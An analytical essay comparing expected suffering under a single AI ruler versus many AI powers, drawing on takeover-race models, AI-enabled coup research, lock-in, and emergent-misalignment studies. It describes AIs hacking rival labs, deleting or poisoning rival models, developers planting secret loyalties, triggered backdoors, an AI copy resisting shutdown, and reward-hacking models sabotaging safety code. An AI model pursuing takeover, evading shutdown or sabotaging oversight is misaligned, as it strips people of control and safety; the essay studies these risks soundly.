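His argument also gives AIs that can't win a race a reason to speed up, because a shorter lag behind the winner leaves it less time to take over. But in the racing model of Armstrong and his co-authors, teams gain speed by dropping precautions, so speeding up to prevent a singleton could make an accident more likely.

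### What AI progress in 2026 shows

Measurements of AI progress give some evidence of how close the race is and how fast models are improving, but very little about attack and defence times.

METR, a group that tests AI capabilities, reported in *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) that the length of tasks that AI models could complete half the time had doubled every 89 days since 2024, compared with about every 196 days since 2019. But METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks, so it can't show whether the strongest models are now widening their lead.

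Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, which combines many tests, also rose faster after early 2024. In Epoch's September 2026 analysis, the best score has grown by 14 points a year since September 2024. That looks more like steady progress than a runaway process. Meanwhile, spending has grown rapidly. Tom's Hardware (2026) reported that Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned about $725 billion of capital spending for the year, 77% more than the year before. We would expect steady gains from fast-growing spending if returns were diminishing. Still, a point on the index isn't a fixed amount of capability, so 14 points now may represent a larger practical gain than 14 points did earlier.

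AI self-improvement may also be only beginning. Anthropic said in September 2026 that its Claude models led 26% of its AI research and development work in August, up from under 1% in February. Humans supervised this work, and Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings behind the figure. The figure does not measure how much AI speeds up the development of the next model.

The race among released models is close. In Artificial Analysis's table of 7 September 2026, one model from Anthropic and one from OpenAI shared first place. But a company's best model may not be public. In October, for example, OpenAI published 722 mathematics manuscripts from a model it had not released. Public rankings also don't measure the lag in Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein's model, which is between AIs that pursue their own goals and can disable each other.

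### The suffering on the way to one power

A sudden takeover might cause very little suffering. Millidge describes an AI that breaks into rival laboratories' computers and deletes their models, or gradually degrades the models by planting small errors. None of the deleted models would have to suffer. But he also considers a biological weapon aimed at the people working on rival projects. Such a weapon might take weeks or months to prepare and could spread far beyond them.

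Most of the expected suffering could come from takeovers that fail. Suppose a successful takeover causes 1 unit of suffering, while a failed one starts a war that causes 1,000. If an attempt has a 90% chance of succeeding, the expected total is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 1,000 = 100.9 units, nearly all of it from the war. Even a leader confident of winning may therefore cause great expected harm by trying.

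A long war would probably be the worst way for a singleton to emerge. It would leave time for famine, taking hostages and interrogating copies of enemies, and losing powers might carry out their threats before they fell. The harm would also be hard to limit in advance, because two well-matched sides could fight for a very long time before either won.

A negotiated merger could put one power in charge without fighting. In the scenario *AI 2027*, an American and a Chinese superintelligence design a new AI to enforce a treaty between them, much like the value handshake described earlier. In *A high-level model of AI bargaining*, DiGiovanni thinks advanced AIs might be able to make credible commitments that humans can't. But what each party can demand in a merger depends partly on how it would fare without one. Each therefore has a reason to build weapons and make threats before the talks, and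 any threats it carries out should be counted when assessing rule by a singleton. If the talks failed, the parties would be better armed than before.

One AI power could come to dominate gradually and peacefully if weaker powers joined it as they fell behind. But a slow rise would give many of those powers a reason to attack while they still could, unless the leader bound itself to compensate them.

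Bostrom also mentions less violent ways a singleton could form. Societies have grown from hunter-gatherer bands into chiefdoms, city-states and nation states, and he thinks the trend is towards a singleton. Better surveillance and lie detection might help one form, while wider use of cryptography might hinder some kinds. Support for one could also grow after a catastrophe, as it did for the League of Nations and the United Nations after the world wars. A singleton founded peacefully could still result from an earlier war. Bostrom adds that trying to prevent a singleton can do harm too, so those trying to unify the world aren't always to blame for the harm a struggle causes.

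The transition's share of total suffering depends on how much suffering follows it. Suppose a singleton rules for a million years after a ten-year war, and each year of the war contains 1,000 times as much suffering as a year of its rule. The war adds 1% to the suffering during the reign. If the singleton's rule causes no suffering, however, the war accounts for the entire total.

### Disputes inside a singleton

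In a 1998 mailing-list message, *Re: SI: Singleton and programming*, Bostrom wrote that a singleton, or single ruling power, could contain many independent minds, including human ones. A ruler that is safe from its subjects may not care what they do to each other, so two provinces might extort each other or fight with weapons too weak to endanger the ruler. How much of this conflict remained would depend on the ruler's values as well as its power.

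The ruler's copies might also disagree with one another. Millidge expects AIs to have less trouble with such disagreement than large human organizations, whose members often pursue their own interests. Copies could share their internal states directly, at perhaps terabytes a second, while people exchange about one word a second. This would prevent many misunderstandings but would not settle conflicts of interest. A copy that cared most about its own survival might resist an order to shut down, even if it understood why the others had given it.

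Copies that start with the same goals may not keep them. Millidge suggests that AIs that keep learning from one another could drift away from their original values even without any competitive pressure. Conflict becomes likely if this drift changes parts of the ruler in different ways. If all the copies changed in the same way, there would be nobody to fight, though the drift could still cause other problems.

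The ruler could catch copying errors by comparing files, but this wouldn't show which learned changes were dangerous. If it had a billion copies and one in a million developed different goals undetected, there would be 1,000 new dissenters every year. They could do little if scattered and unaware of each other, but a thousand in control of the same weapons might start a civil war.

A ruler could prevent this by freezing its copies' goals or by inspecting and resetting them often. But if the copies were sentient, constant policing might make them suffer, so internal peace might reduce total suffering less than it seems to.

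### Colonies that are hard to govern

A message takes more than four years to reach the nearest star beyond the Sun, and the reply takes just as long. Across the Milky Way, which is about 100,000 light years wide, a question and its answer could take 200,000 years. A ruler on Earth couldn't direct events at such distances, and by the time it heard of a rebellion, the rebels might have controlled their star for centuries.

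Millidge also thinks that distance favours established defenders, so the ruler might be unable to retake a colony that broke away. The ruler would then no longer be a singleton if the colony was strong enough to defy it.

The same advantage for defenders gives a leading AI a second opportunity to become dominant. If it could stop its rivals from launching self-replicating probes, it could take almost all the reachable universe while they survived at home. Millidge suggests it might prevent launches by cutting the rivals off from most of the Sun's energy. But it would have to keep them from launching for thousands or perhaps millions of years, until its own distant colonies were too well established to remove. A blockade that long would give the rivals plenty of time and reason to form a coalition and break out.

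A singleton could try to keep its colonies loyal by giving them exact copies of its goals. Each colony could then act as the singleton would want without waiting for orders, as long as the goals weren't indexical (defined relative to whoever holds them) and the colonies' values didn't drift apart. A singleton that doubted those values would stay the same might settle fewer stars.

Strong defences also don't prevent extortion. A breakaway colony could threaten to create suffering minds in its own territory without sending a ship. A colony 50 light years away would wait a century for a reply to its demand, and at that distance the ruler might never find out whether the colony had created the minds. Extortion between stars may therefore be uncommon, but a colony that carried out its threat could cause a great deal of suffering long before anyone could intervene.

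### Contact with other civilizations

The widely separated singletons that Bostrom describes couldn't fight or extort one another. Once two of them came within reach of each other, all the problems of a multipolar order could return.

*If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare* (2021), by Hanson, Daniel Martin, Calvin McCarter and Jonathan Paulson, models civilizations that expand rapidly, visibly change the regions they occupy, and prevent other advanced life from arising there. The model depends on how fast these civilizations expand, how often they appear, and how many unlikely steps life must pass through first. The paper estimates that they already control 40–50% of the universe's volume, and that we could meet one in roughly 200 million to 2 billion years.

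Their evidence is indirect, since nobody has seen an alien civilization. They argue that humans appeared surprisingly early in the history of the universe, and that the best explanation is that expanding civilizations will leave no room for later species. How surprising our arrival is depends on how many unlikely steps intelligent life requires and how long planets remain habitable, both of which are uncertain. If we aren't early, there may be far fewer expanding civilizations, and a singleton might never meet one.

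A civilization might have little warning of another's approach. If the other started 100 million light years away and expanded at 90% of the speed of light, its light would arrive only about 11 million years before its ships (ignoring the expansion of space). That would be long enough to prepare defences, but exchanging even two messages each way might take tens of millions of years while the civilizations were still far apart.

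The Lag-Attack-Defense model is of little use for understanding a meeting between two civilizations that each span thousands of galaxies. Neither could destroy the other in one attack, even if it was millions of years ahead. Defenders would probably have the advantage, which makes rapid conquest unlikely. Extortion might be a greater danger, because civilizations with no shared history might have made incompatible commitments long before they met.

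A multipolar civilization would face the same neighbours, so contact with them isn't a reason to prefer it to a singleton. Any one of its powers could start a war with the neighbours or give in to their threats, and the others might be unable to prevent it. A singleton could negotiate for everyone and enforce the agreement across its territory, but if it made a reckless commitment, there would be no other power at home to refuse to take part.

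## Cruel or mistaken values in sole control

A singleton would also contain no other power that could resist a cruel order. Outsiders ended some of the worst governments of the twentieth century. Allied armies conquered Germany and liberated Hitler's camps, and a Vietnamese invasion drove Pol Pot from power in Cambodia in 1979. No outside army could do this to a singleton. If its ruler enjoyed cruelty or didn't care about pain, the harm could reach everyone it governed and last as long as it ruled.

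The main argument against a singleton is that its values might be cruel or mistaken. How strong this argument is depends on how likely a sole ruler is to have such values and how much suffering each kind would cause. The values might come from a human who seized power with the help of AI, or from the training of an AI ruler.

### Malevolent people

Althaus and Baumann (2020), in *Reducing long-term risks from malevolent actors*, link dictators with highly narcissistic, psychopathic or sadistic traits to some of the greatest catastrophes in history. They describe malevolence using four overlapping traits that psychologists call the Dark Tetrad:

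- Machiavellianism is a readiness to manipulate and deceive others for one's own benefit, with little concern for morality.
- Narcissism is an inflated sense of one's own importance and a need for admiration.
- Psychopathy combines boldness and impulsiveness with a lack of empathy or guilt.
- Sadism is taking pleasure in other people's pain.

Hitler ordered his executioners to hang the men behind the 1944 attempt to assassinate him with piano wire. According to his minister Albert Speer, he loved the film of their deaths and had it shown over and over.

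People who have one of these traits often have others. The meta-analysis *The Malevolent Side of Human Nature* (2017) found substantial correlations among narcissism, Machiavellianism and psychopathy. Someone who enjoys hurting people is therefore more likely than average to be manipulative and to want power.

*What is malevolence?* collects estimates of how common such traits are:

| Measure | Share of people |
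|---|---|
| Psychopathy in the general population, using all available tests | 4.5% |
| Psychopathy in the general population, using a checklist that emphasizes criminal behaviour | 1.2% |
| Psychopathy among managers, executives and some other professionals | 12.9% |
| Narcissistic personality disorder, depending on the study | 1.9–6.2% |
| Would like to make some people suffer, even if it meant going to hell with them | 16.7% |
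| Would take a punch if someone they disliked would then get two | 21.1% |

The last two figures come from more than 37,000 people in over 30 countries. Some people may have been joking or thinking of one person they hated, while others may have hidden feelings they were ashamed of. The psychopathy figures are uncertain too, with a plausible range around 4.5% of 1.6% to 7.9%.

Even if malevolent people are rare, they may be more common among rulers. If 2% of people were dangerously malevolent and each was five times as likely as anyone else to reach the top, about 9% of rulers would be malevolent. *What is malevolence?* gives several reasons to expect such an effect. Narcissists often make a good first impression, Machiavellians plan patiently, and people with few moral scruples have more ways to get ahead. In one study, candidates for German state parliaments scored 0.5–0.7 points higher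 than students on a five-point scale of dark traits.

Some of these traits also hold people back. Impulsive psychopaths often end up in prison, and narcissists may lose support once others see through them. Althaus and Baumann worry most about malevolent people with good self-control. Because these people rarely see a therapist or get caught committing crimes, studies of patients and prisoners provide little information about them.

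It is also hard to tell how much a ruler's personality matters. Historians may look harder for signs of cruelty in leaders who did great harm, and extremist ideologies or political chaos might explain their atrocities instead. Althaus and Baumann reply that some people who rose within autocratic systems, such as Mikhail Gorbachev and Juan Carlos I of Spain, governed comparatively well. They are only somewhat confident that malevolent leaders make war and extremism more likely, and they call the evidence fairly weak.

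It is even less clear whether a sadist would want suffering on an astronomical scale. A ruler who watched a different victim every minute for sixteen hours a day would see about 350,000 victims a year. That would be horrifying, but far too small in scale to be an s-risk. The total could become astronomical if the ruler ran millions of copies of himself, or if he took satisfaction in knowing about suffering he never saw. *What is malevolence?* lists the second possibility as an open research question.

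### How one person could gain sole control

Dictators have always needed other people. Soldiers can refuse to fire on a crowd, and officials can resign or leak a plan. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025), in *AI-Enabled Coups*, argue that AI could remove this obstacle by doing the work of soldiers and officials. They describe several ways a small group might use it:

- A head of state could replace human staff with AIs that obey only him.
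- A developer could give AIs a secret loyalty before selling them to governments and armies. Those AIs could then pass the loyalty on to the successors they helped to design.
- The leaders of one AI project could keep the best systems for themselves and use them to plan strategy, design weapons and break into computers.

Davidson and his co-authors recommend that developers train AIs to refuse to help with coups, check them for secret loyalties, and share access to powerful systems among several parties. These measures would work best before anyone had a large lead, because someone who already controlled the strongest AIs could ignore rules or dismiss auditors.

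The Center on Long-Term Risk points out that progress in AI safety could give malevolent people control over a powerful technology, by making AIs better at following human intentions. But malevolent people tend to take risks, so Althaus and Baumann expect them to be more likely to skip precautions. A would-be dictator who hurried might lose control to an AI with unrelated goals, and his cruelty would then not affect what followed.

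If he succeeded, he could leave power to an AI that shared his values, or rule as a computer copy of his own brain. The choice of the first person to copy could matter a great deal, because thousands of later minds might descend from that one scan. Althaus and Baumann propose screening candidates for copying, along with anyone whose judgments train a powerful AI. But existing tests rely mostly on interviews and questionnaires, and a clever person can lie in both. Brain scans might eventually be harder to fool, but a government could misuse any trusted test by declaring its opponents psychopaths.

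### Why such rule might last

In *The Totalitarian Threat*, the economist Bryan Caplan (2008) examines why totalitarian governments have not lasted. Nazi Germany lost a war, and the Soviet Union and China changed after their most brutal rulers died and less committed successors took over. Caplan thinks the existence of freer and richer countries also weakened these governments, because it gave their elites a reason to doubt what they were doing. Under a totalitarian world government, elites would have no such countries for comparison. Caplan guesses there is a 5% chance that such a government will arise in the next thousand years and last at least another thousand.

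He was thinking of human rulers with better surveillance and longer lives, but an AI ruler wouldn't have to die. *AGI and Lock-In* (Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, 2022) argues that advanced AI could preserve a set of values for an extremely long time, partly because computers can correct errors in stored information. Suppose a ruler keeps several copies of its goals, each with a 1% chance of becoming corrupted in any year, and repairs them annually to match the majority. A majority would be corrupt about once in 3,400 years with three copies, and about once in 80 million years with nine.

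An AI that keeps learning could still drift away from its goals even if they were stored safely. A ruler could guard against this by regularly consulting an unchanged copy of its original self, although that copy might misjudge situations its makers never imagined.

The length of a cruel reign matters as much as its intensity. If a ruler has a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of falling from power or changing its mind, its reign will last a thousand years on average. Reducing that chance to 1 in a million would multiply both the average reign and the expected suffering by a thousand. Althaus and Baumann imagine Hitler or Stalin with an obedient AGI, an ageless computer copy of his mind, and nobody left to restrain him.

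### Rulers who think wrongdoers deserve to suffer

A ruler can cause terrible suffering without enjoying it. Retributivists believe it is good in itself for wrongdoers to suffer, even if the punishment neither deters nor reforms anyone. Many people share this belief to some degree, and most of them would limit the punishment, but a few would not. *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* reports a survey of 1,084 people in which 11–14% of those in the United States, the United Kingdom and Pakistan agreed that if hell didn't exist, we should create it to punish evil people.

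Answering a survey has no consequences, and many of these people might be unable to order such a punishment. But retribution could grow to an astronomical scale more easily than sadism, because a retributivist doesn't need to watch the suffering. A ruler who believes justice demands that every wrongdoer suffer has a reason to punish all of them, however many there are. *Two sources of human misalignment that may resist a long reflection* warns that fanatics may count everyone outside their own ideology as a wrongdoer, which could make the number very large.

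Future technology would remove the limit that the human lifespan places on punishment. Suppose a ruler with 10 billion subjects condemns 1 in 10,000 of them. If each of these million people suffers severely for 50 years and then dies, the total is 50 million years of suffering. If the ruler keeps them alive and suffering for a million years, the total is a trillion years.

The Center on Long-Term Risk thinks retributive values could persist because they have been common throughout history, and a ruler might also use harsh punishments to display power. An AI could pick up the same attitudes from human writing. The Center mentions the vengeful replies that Microsoft's Bing chatbot gave users in early 2023 as a possible example. A chatbot that briefly imitates an angry person is very different from a ruler with a lasting belief in punishment, but the text it learned from contains many arguments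 for that belief.

### Near misses

In a near miss, an attempt to give an AI good values almost succeeds but produces an AI that creates what it should have prevented. For example, an AI designed to prevent suffering has to recognize suffering, measure it and predict which actions would increase it. If an error reverses its goal, it will use the same knowledge to create as much suffering as it can. An AI that wanted only paperclips would have no such knowledge built into its goals and no reason to acquire it.

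A small version of this happened in 2019, when researchers at OpenAI were training a language model to write text that people would rate highly. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon, Wu and colleagues, 2019) reports that a change to the code reversed the sign of the reward, so the model learned to write what people rated lowest. That would normally have produced gibberish, but the same bug affected a penalty that kept the model's writing close to natural language, so the text stayed fluent. The researchers had told their raters to give very low scores to sexually explicit passages, and the model soon wrote nothing else. The researchers were asleep during the training and found the problem when it had finished.

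The incident shows that a sign error can get through a professional team's checks and leave a model competent at the wrong task. It did no harm because the error was obvious as soon as anyone read the output. A complete reversal of a more capable AI's goals would probably be just as obvious unless the AI hid them or had already taken control.

Subtler mistakes could be harder to catch. An AI might care about conscious minds but misunderstand happiness, and fill the universe with minds that it wrongly believed were happy. It might also learn human values accurately but give some of them far too much weight. Sotala and Gloor give an example from Victorian London, where some people opposed anaesthesia during childbirth because it might cause "improper" dreams. An AI that learned from such people might protect propriety even when this caused a great deal of pain.

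Near misses complicate the case for making AIs share human values. In the table, an AI with good values causes no suffering, an indifferent one causes 1,000 units, and a near miss causes 1,000,000. The table's probabilities are invented.

| | Good values | Indifferent | Near miss | Expected suffering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Little safety work | 50% | 49% | 1% | 10,490 |
| More safety work, but more near misses | 70% | 28% | 2% | 20,280 |
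| More safety work and fewer near misses | 70% | 29.5% | 0.5% | 5,295 |

In the second row, the developers are much more likely to succeed, but expected suffering almost doubles. The Center on Long-Term Risk therefore doubts that work on aligning AI with human values reliably reduces s-risks. Nobody knows whether real safety work would change the probabilities as in the second row or as in the third.

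One precaution is to design AIs so that no small change could make them seek suffering. Sotala and Gloor discuss a proposal by Yudkowsky never to give an AI a complete representation of human values. An AI without a description of the worst possible worlds could not aim for them if its goal were reversed. Another precaution is to give the AI a modest fallback goal that takes over if its main goal fails a safety check. Sotala and Gloor warn against choosing the reduction of suffering as the fallback, because it would expose the AI to extortion. This fallback would be safer for a singleton, which would have no rivals to extort it.

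### Cruelty that emerges from training

Experiments on language models suggest that surprisingly little training can make a helpful model behave maliciously. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley, Tan, Warncke and colleagues (2025) trained OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which a user asks for programming help and the assistant supplies code with a security flaw, without mentioning the flaw. None of the examples expressed a wish to hurt people. The researchers then asked the model eight open-ended questions unrelated to code. About 20% of its answers were misaligned, meaning harmful or hostile to people, compared with none from the original model. On a broader set of questions, the rate was about 6%. The model sometimes said that AIs should enslave humans, and when asked what it would do as ruler of the world, it sometimes said it would kill its opponents.

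When the users in the examples said they needed insecure code for a computer security class, training on the same code left the model's other answers harmless, so the flawed code alone didn't cause the hostile answers. Without that explanation, the model seems to have learned something about the kind of assistant that would secretly sabotage a user's work. In another version, the researchers included the flawed code only when a particular phrase appeared in the prompt. That model gave hostile answers to prompts with the phrase and otherwise seemed normal, so an ordinary test could easily have missed the problem.

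Turner, Soligo, Taylor and colleagues (2025) later found stronger effects in *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment*. They trained models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or encouragement to take up dangerous sports. Up to 40% of the models' answers to unrelated questions were misaligned, and the effect appeared even in a model with only half a billion parameters. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour, Watkins and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) traced much of the behaviour to an internal pattern that they called a "toxic persona". Further training on a few hundred good examples largely restored normal behaviour.

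Those researchers chose harmful training examples on purpose. MacDiarmid, Wright, Uesato and colleagues (2025), in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, studied a more realistic cause. They gave a model information about ways to cheat on programming tasks, then trained it on tasks where cheating worked. Once the model had learned to cheat, it also became more deceptive in other situations. In 12% of trials, it tried to sabotage code for a safety research project. Telling the model during training that cheating was acceptable greatly reduced these wider effects, though it still cheated.

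These results make it harder to assume that an AI will be either helpful or indifferent. A model that learns from human writing also learns what villains are like, and minor training mistakes can make it behave like one. But the experiments are much weaker evidence about cruelty than about hostility in general, because the researchers counted dangerous advice and a wish for power as misaligned, as well as threats of violence. Nobody has shown that such a model has a stable goal of causing suffering, or that it would keep one after becoming much more capable. The change is easy to reverse, which is reassuring while humans are still training the model, but if an AI with this disposition became a singleton, nobody could retrain it.

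Training could also make an AI malevolent even if it had no malevolent humans to imitate. Althaus and Baumann suggest that if traits like psychopathy and sadism helped some of our ancestors, similar behaviour might help an AI in training, as spite might, especially where many agents compete.

### Suffering that the ruler doesn't intend

A singleton that wasn't cruel could still cause vast incidental suffering among its digital workers or the minds it used for research. Even a selfish agent among equals has reason to consider how others feel, since they can refuse to cooperate. Sotala and Gloor note that a singleton may have no such reason.

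An indifferent ruler could cause more suffering than a sadistic one. Suppose an indifferent ruler runs 10<sup>15</sup> digital workers, each of which suffers severely 1% of the time. This is as much suffering as 10<sup>13</sup> workers suffering severely all the time. A sadistic ruler with the same resources might use a thousandth of them to make 10<sup>12</sup> victims suffer severely all the time, which is a tenth as much suffering. The sadistic ruler would cause more suffering than the indifferent one only if it used more than 1% of its resources for cruelty.

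These numbers assume that work makes the workers suffer, which may be false. An indifferent ruler would choose whichever design used less energy, painful or painless, even if the saving were only 0.1%. Sotala and Gloor cite an argument that people are generally "not evil, just lazy". On this view, factory farming exists because it is the cheapest way to produce meat, and it might disappear if growing meat from cells became cheaper. A singleton that cared even slightly about suffering could also accept some inefficiency, because no competitor could take advantage of it.

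Some values that seem humane could lead to the same result as indifference. A ruler might care deeply about humans but ignore digital minds. A classical utilitarian ruler might accept suffering to colonize space sooner. Sotala and Gloor cite Bostrom's estimate that each second of delay in colonizing space loses 10<sup>14</sup> potential lives, or almost 9 × 10<sup>18</sup> per day. A ruler that took this estimate literally might use suffering workers to build its first colonies if designing workers that felt no pain would take even a day longer.

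Too much tolerance could also be a mistake. Sotala and Gloor imagine the creators of the first superintelligence telling it to give every living human a planet or galaxy to govern as they please. If one person in 10,000 used this freedom to torment others, a population of 8 billion would include 800,000 tormentors. The singleton would keep the peace between them and protect them from anyone who tried to intervene.

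### How far the replies reach

Defenders of a singleton can answer that most possible goals, such as making paperclips or finding prime numbers, have nothing to do with suffering, and very few involve cruelty. The Center on Long-Term Risk accepts this, and it is a good reason not to expect cruelty from an AI whose training has gone completely wrong. But developers train AIs on human writing and try to make them care about people, so the resulting goals are more likely than random ones to involve suffering, whether by preventing it or causing it. The argument also doesn't apply to human dictators, and an indifferent ruler could still cause suffering if it found suffering workers useful.

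Another reply is that a secure ruler has little use for terror. Dictators often torture people to frighten their opponents, and a singleton would have no opponents worth frightening. A commenter on *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* similarly asks why a "pure conqueror" would want to inflict extreme, eternal suffering on anyone. This is convincing for rulers who use cruelty only as a tool, but sadists and retributivists want suffering for its own sake and would have more freedom to cause it once they were safe. Some human rulers might also never feel safe, and might keep hunting for traitors after none were left. *What is malevolence?* describes a type of narcissism that combines sadism with deep paranoia, which writers have attributed to many dictators.

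The most important reply is that a good singleton could end cruelty everywhere. In a world of many powers, one might torment its own subjects while the others decided that a war to free them would be too destructive. A compassionate singleton could forbid such torment. Sotala and Gloor argue that a superintelligence with good values could prevent almost any outcome that involves great suffering, including cruelty by individuals and unintended harm from competition.

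This benefit is as large as the danger, but depends on getting the ruler's values right before it takes control. Suppose a world of many powers would contain 100 units of suffering, a good singleton none, and a bad one 10,000. A singleton would then reduce expected suffering only if its chance of being bad were below 1%. If a bad singleton would cause only 200 units, the chance would only have to be below 50%. To end suffering everywhere, even a well-intentioned singleton would have to recognize every kind of mind that can suffer, including the ones that do its own work.

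## Comparing the expected suffering of the two orders

Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein tentatively conclude that humanity would be safer with a large population of AGIs than with one AGI that has defeated all the others. In their thought experiment, each new AGI has a 10% chance of sharing humanity's values. If one AGI defeats the rest, humanity has a 10% chance of a friendly ruler. If a large population survives instead, about 10% of the AGIs will be friendly.

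Their main reason is that a friendly minority of AGIs could defend humans and bargain on their behalf. Even if most were unfriendly, humans might keep some influence by joining a coalition, as small states do in international politics.

How much this helps depends on how many friendly powers humanity needs. If one friendly power out of 50 could protect humans, their chance of survival would be 1 − 0.9<sup>50</sup>, or about 99.5%. If a majority had to be friendly, the chance would be practically zero, and humanity would have better odds under a single ruler. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein also accept that AGIs might fight long, indecisive wars in which humanity became a "civilian casualty". If such wars were likely enough, a single ruler could again be safer.

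A future in which humanity survives can contain more suffering than one in which it goes extinct. An AI that painlessly killed every human and then filled the galaxy with unfeeling paperclip factories would cause hardly any suffering. A future in which humans survived as hostages would count as a success if only survival mattered. If 10% of the powers were friendly, they might be able to save humanity without stopping the other 90% from causing suffering in their own territory.

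### Why dividing power leaves the average unchanged

The model in this section is only an illustration, and its numbers are invented. In the model, the world's resources total one unit, and a cruel agent does 1 unit of harm for each unit of resources it controls. Every agent has the same probability *v* of being cruel, whatever the others are like. "Cruel" covers any values that lead an agent to cause suffering, so an indifferent agent that caused a hundredth as much harm would count as a hundredth of a cruel one.

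A singleton then causes an expected harm of *v*. If *N* equal powers divide the resources, each controls 1/*N* of them, and on average *Nv* of the powers are cruel. The expected harm is *Nv* × 1/*N*, again *v*. Dividing power only narrows the spread of outcomes, as the table shows for a *v* of 1%.

| Number of equal powers | Expected harm | Chance that no power is cruel | Chance that cruel powers hold over half the resources |
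|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 99% | 1% |
| 10 | 0.01 | 90% | About 1 in 5 billion |
| 100 | 0.01 | 37% | Practically zero |

Expected suffering gives no reason to prefer rule by one power or by many. One power is the better choice for someone who wants the best chance of a world without any cruelty, but someone who mainly wants to avoid a world of total cruelty should prefer many.

This result depends on harm being proportional to resources. Suppose harm grew with the square root of resources, because a sadist could satisfy most of his wish to hurt people with a small territory. Dividing power among 100 agents would then multiply the expected harm by ten. If harm grew with the square of resources, because the worst projects needed a vast territory, the same division would reduce the expected harm to a hundredth of its original level.

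### What could make the averages differ

Even if harm is proportional to resources, the two orders could differ in four ways:

- The agents that gain sole control may be more or less likely to be cruel than the members of a multipolar order. Call the two probabilities *v*<sub>S</sub> and *v*<sub>M</sub>.
- Other powers may prevent a share *k* of the harm that cruel agents would otherwise do. Nobody can restrain a singleton in this way.
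- Rival powers may spend a share *t* of all resources on carrying out threats. Suffering from wars and arms races among them would count in the same way.
- A singleton may have to win a war to gain control. Call the expected harm from that war *w*, as a fraction of what a cruel singleton would do over its whole reign.

The expected harm is *v*<sub>S</sub> + *w* under a singleton and (1 − *k*)*v*<sub>M</sub> + *t* under many powers. If we ignore war (*w* = 0), the expected harm is lower under many powers when *t* is less than *v*<sub>S</sub> − (1 − *k*)*v*<sub>M</sub>. For example, if the probabilities of cruelty, *v*<sub>S</sub> and *v*<sub>M</sub>, are both 1% and other powers prevent half the harm (*k* = 0.5), *t* must be less than 0.5% of all resources.

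| Assumption | *v*<sub>S</sub> | *v*<sub>M</sub> | *k* | Many powers do better if *t* is below |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 1% | 1% | 50% | 0.5% |
| No restraint | 1% | 1% | 0% | Never better |
| Strong restraint | 1% | 1% | 90% | 0.9% |
| Ruthless agents tend to win sole control | 5% | 1% | 50% | 4.5% |
| Careful design of the singleton | 0.1% | 1% | 50% | Never better |
| Competition favours spite | 1% | 3% | 50% | Never better |
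| Cruelty is very rare everywhere | 0.01% | 0.01% | 50% | 0.005% |

The last row implies that if cruel values are equally rare in both orders, even a tiny amount of harm from threats makes a multipolar order worse than a singleton, because it has little cruelty to restrain. People who think hardly any AI would be cruel therefore have more reason to worry about threats between AIs than about a bad singleton.

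The fourth row reflects an argument in *Multipolar AI is Underrated* that putting ultimate power in one organization sets off an intense struggle for it inside the organization, and that malevolent people often win such struggles. But people might instead design a singleton with great care, while agents in a multipolar order might be pressured to become spiteful. If a singleton were only a tenth as likely to be cruel as each of many powers, the many powers would have to prevent more than 90% of the cruelty among them to do better than the singleton, even without any threats.

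The limits would also be lower if threats did more harm than cruelty for the same resources, as they might if threateners chose what their targets most feared. If each unit spent on threats did 10 units of harm, the limit in the starting case would fall from 0.5% of resources to 0.05%.

War before a singleton takes power usually changes the result less. Suppose a war lasted 100 years and caused suffering at the same rate as a cruel reign. If the singleton then ruled for a million years, *w* would be 0.01%, and the limit on *t* would rise only from 0.5% to 0.51%. If it ruled for 10,000 years, *w* would be 1% and the limit would rise to 1.5%. The war would matter even less if it took place on one planet and the singleton later ruled a galaxy.

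The Center on Long-Term Risk's *How Would Catastrophic Risks Affect Prospects for Compromise?* considers whether a catastrophe's effects on later politics might matter more than its immediate harm. For example, a war that left the survivors bitter could make the eventual ruler crueler, or many surviving powers less willing to compromise. *Multipolar AI is Underrated* adds that even the prospect of one group taking over might lead its rivals to attack first. An attempt to create a singleton could therefore cause a terrible war and still leave many powers in place.

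Nobody has measured any of these quantities for AI civilizations. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *A Lower Bound on the Importance of Promoting Cooperation* similarly describes the settings behind its own estimate as "so noisy and arbitrary" that it discourages comparing the result with ordinary cost-effectiveness figures. The model here is useful mainly for identifying which assumptions people disagree about.

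### AIs with similar training

The model assumes that each power's values are independent of the others'. But if several AIs came from the same training method, one flaw could make all of them cruel, in which case none would restrain the others.

Suppose there is an 80% chance that all the powers share the same values and a 20% chance that their values are independent. The chance that every power is cruel is then about 0.8%, almost as high as the 1% chance of a cruel singleton, so dividing power provides little protection against the worst case. If other powers can prevent half the cruelty when values are independent and none when they are shared, they prevent 10% of it on average. The limit on threats therefore falls from 0.5% to 0.1% of resources.

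But shared values might also prevent threats. If threats occurred only when the powers' values were independent, average spending on threats would fall by 80% too. Many powers would still do better if they spent less than 0.5% of resources on threats in those cases, but the difference in expected harm between the two orders would be a fifth as large.

Whether shared values make conflict between AIs less likely depends on which values they share. If each AI wants to control the most territory itself, they would still have reason to threaten each other, and they would have lost most of the benefit of diversity without removing the danger of conflict.

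Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein's thought experiment is also weaker if the AGIs are trained in similar ways. If a widely used training method has a 10% chance of working, there is a 90% chance that none of the AGIs it produces will be friendly, however many there are. Having more AGIs helps only if their developers make different mistakes.

### Restraint through compromise

Other powers could restrain a cruel one by force, and might also do so through trade. *Gains from Trade through Compromise* (Tomasik, 2013) describes two groups racing to control the first AGI. Deep ecologists want to preserve wild ecosystems, including the suffering in them. Animal welfarists want to reduce that suffering, even if this means eliminating most habitats. If each group has a 50% chance of winning and values winning at 100 and losing at 0, the race has an expected value of 50 for each.

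A compromise could be better for both. The ecologists might care most about species diversity and large animals, so the welfarists could focus on reducing the number of insects. Robots that didn't suffer might replace some of the other animals. If each side valued this arrangement at 60, both would prefer it to a gamble worth 50.

The terms of a compromise depend on each side's power. In another of Tomasik's examples, the ecologists have an 80% chance of winning a conflict and the welfarists have a 20% chance. The Nash bargaining solution gives the ecologists a utility of about 88 and the welfarists about 34, so both expect to do better than they would by fighting. But digital workers with no power would benefit from such a deal only if a powerful party cared about them.

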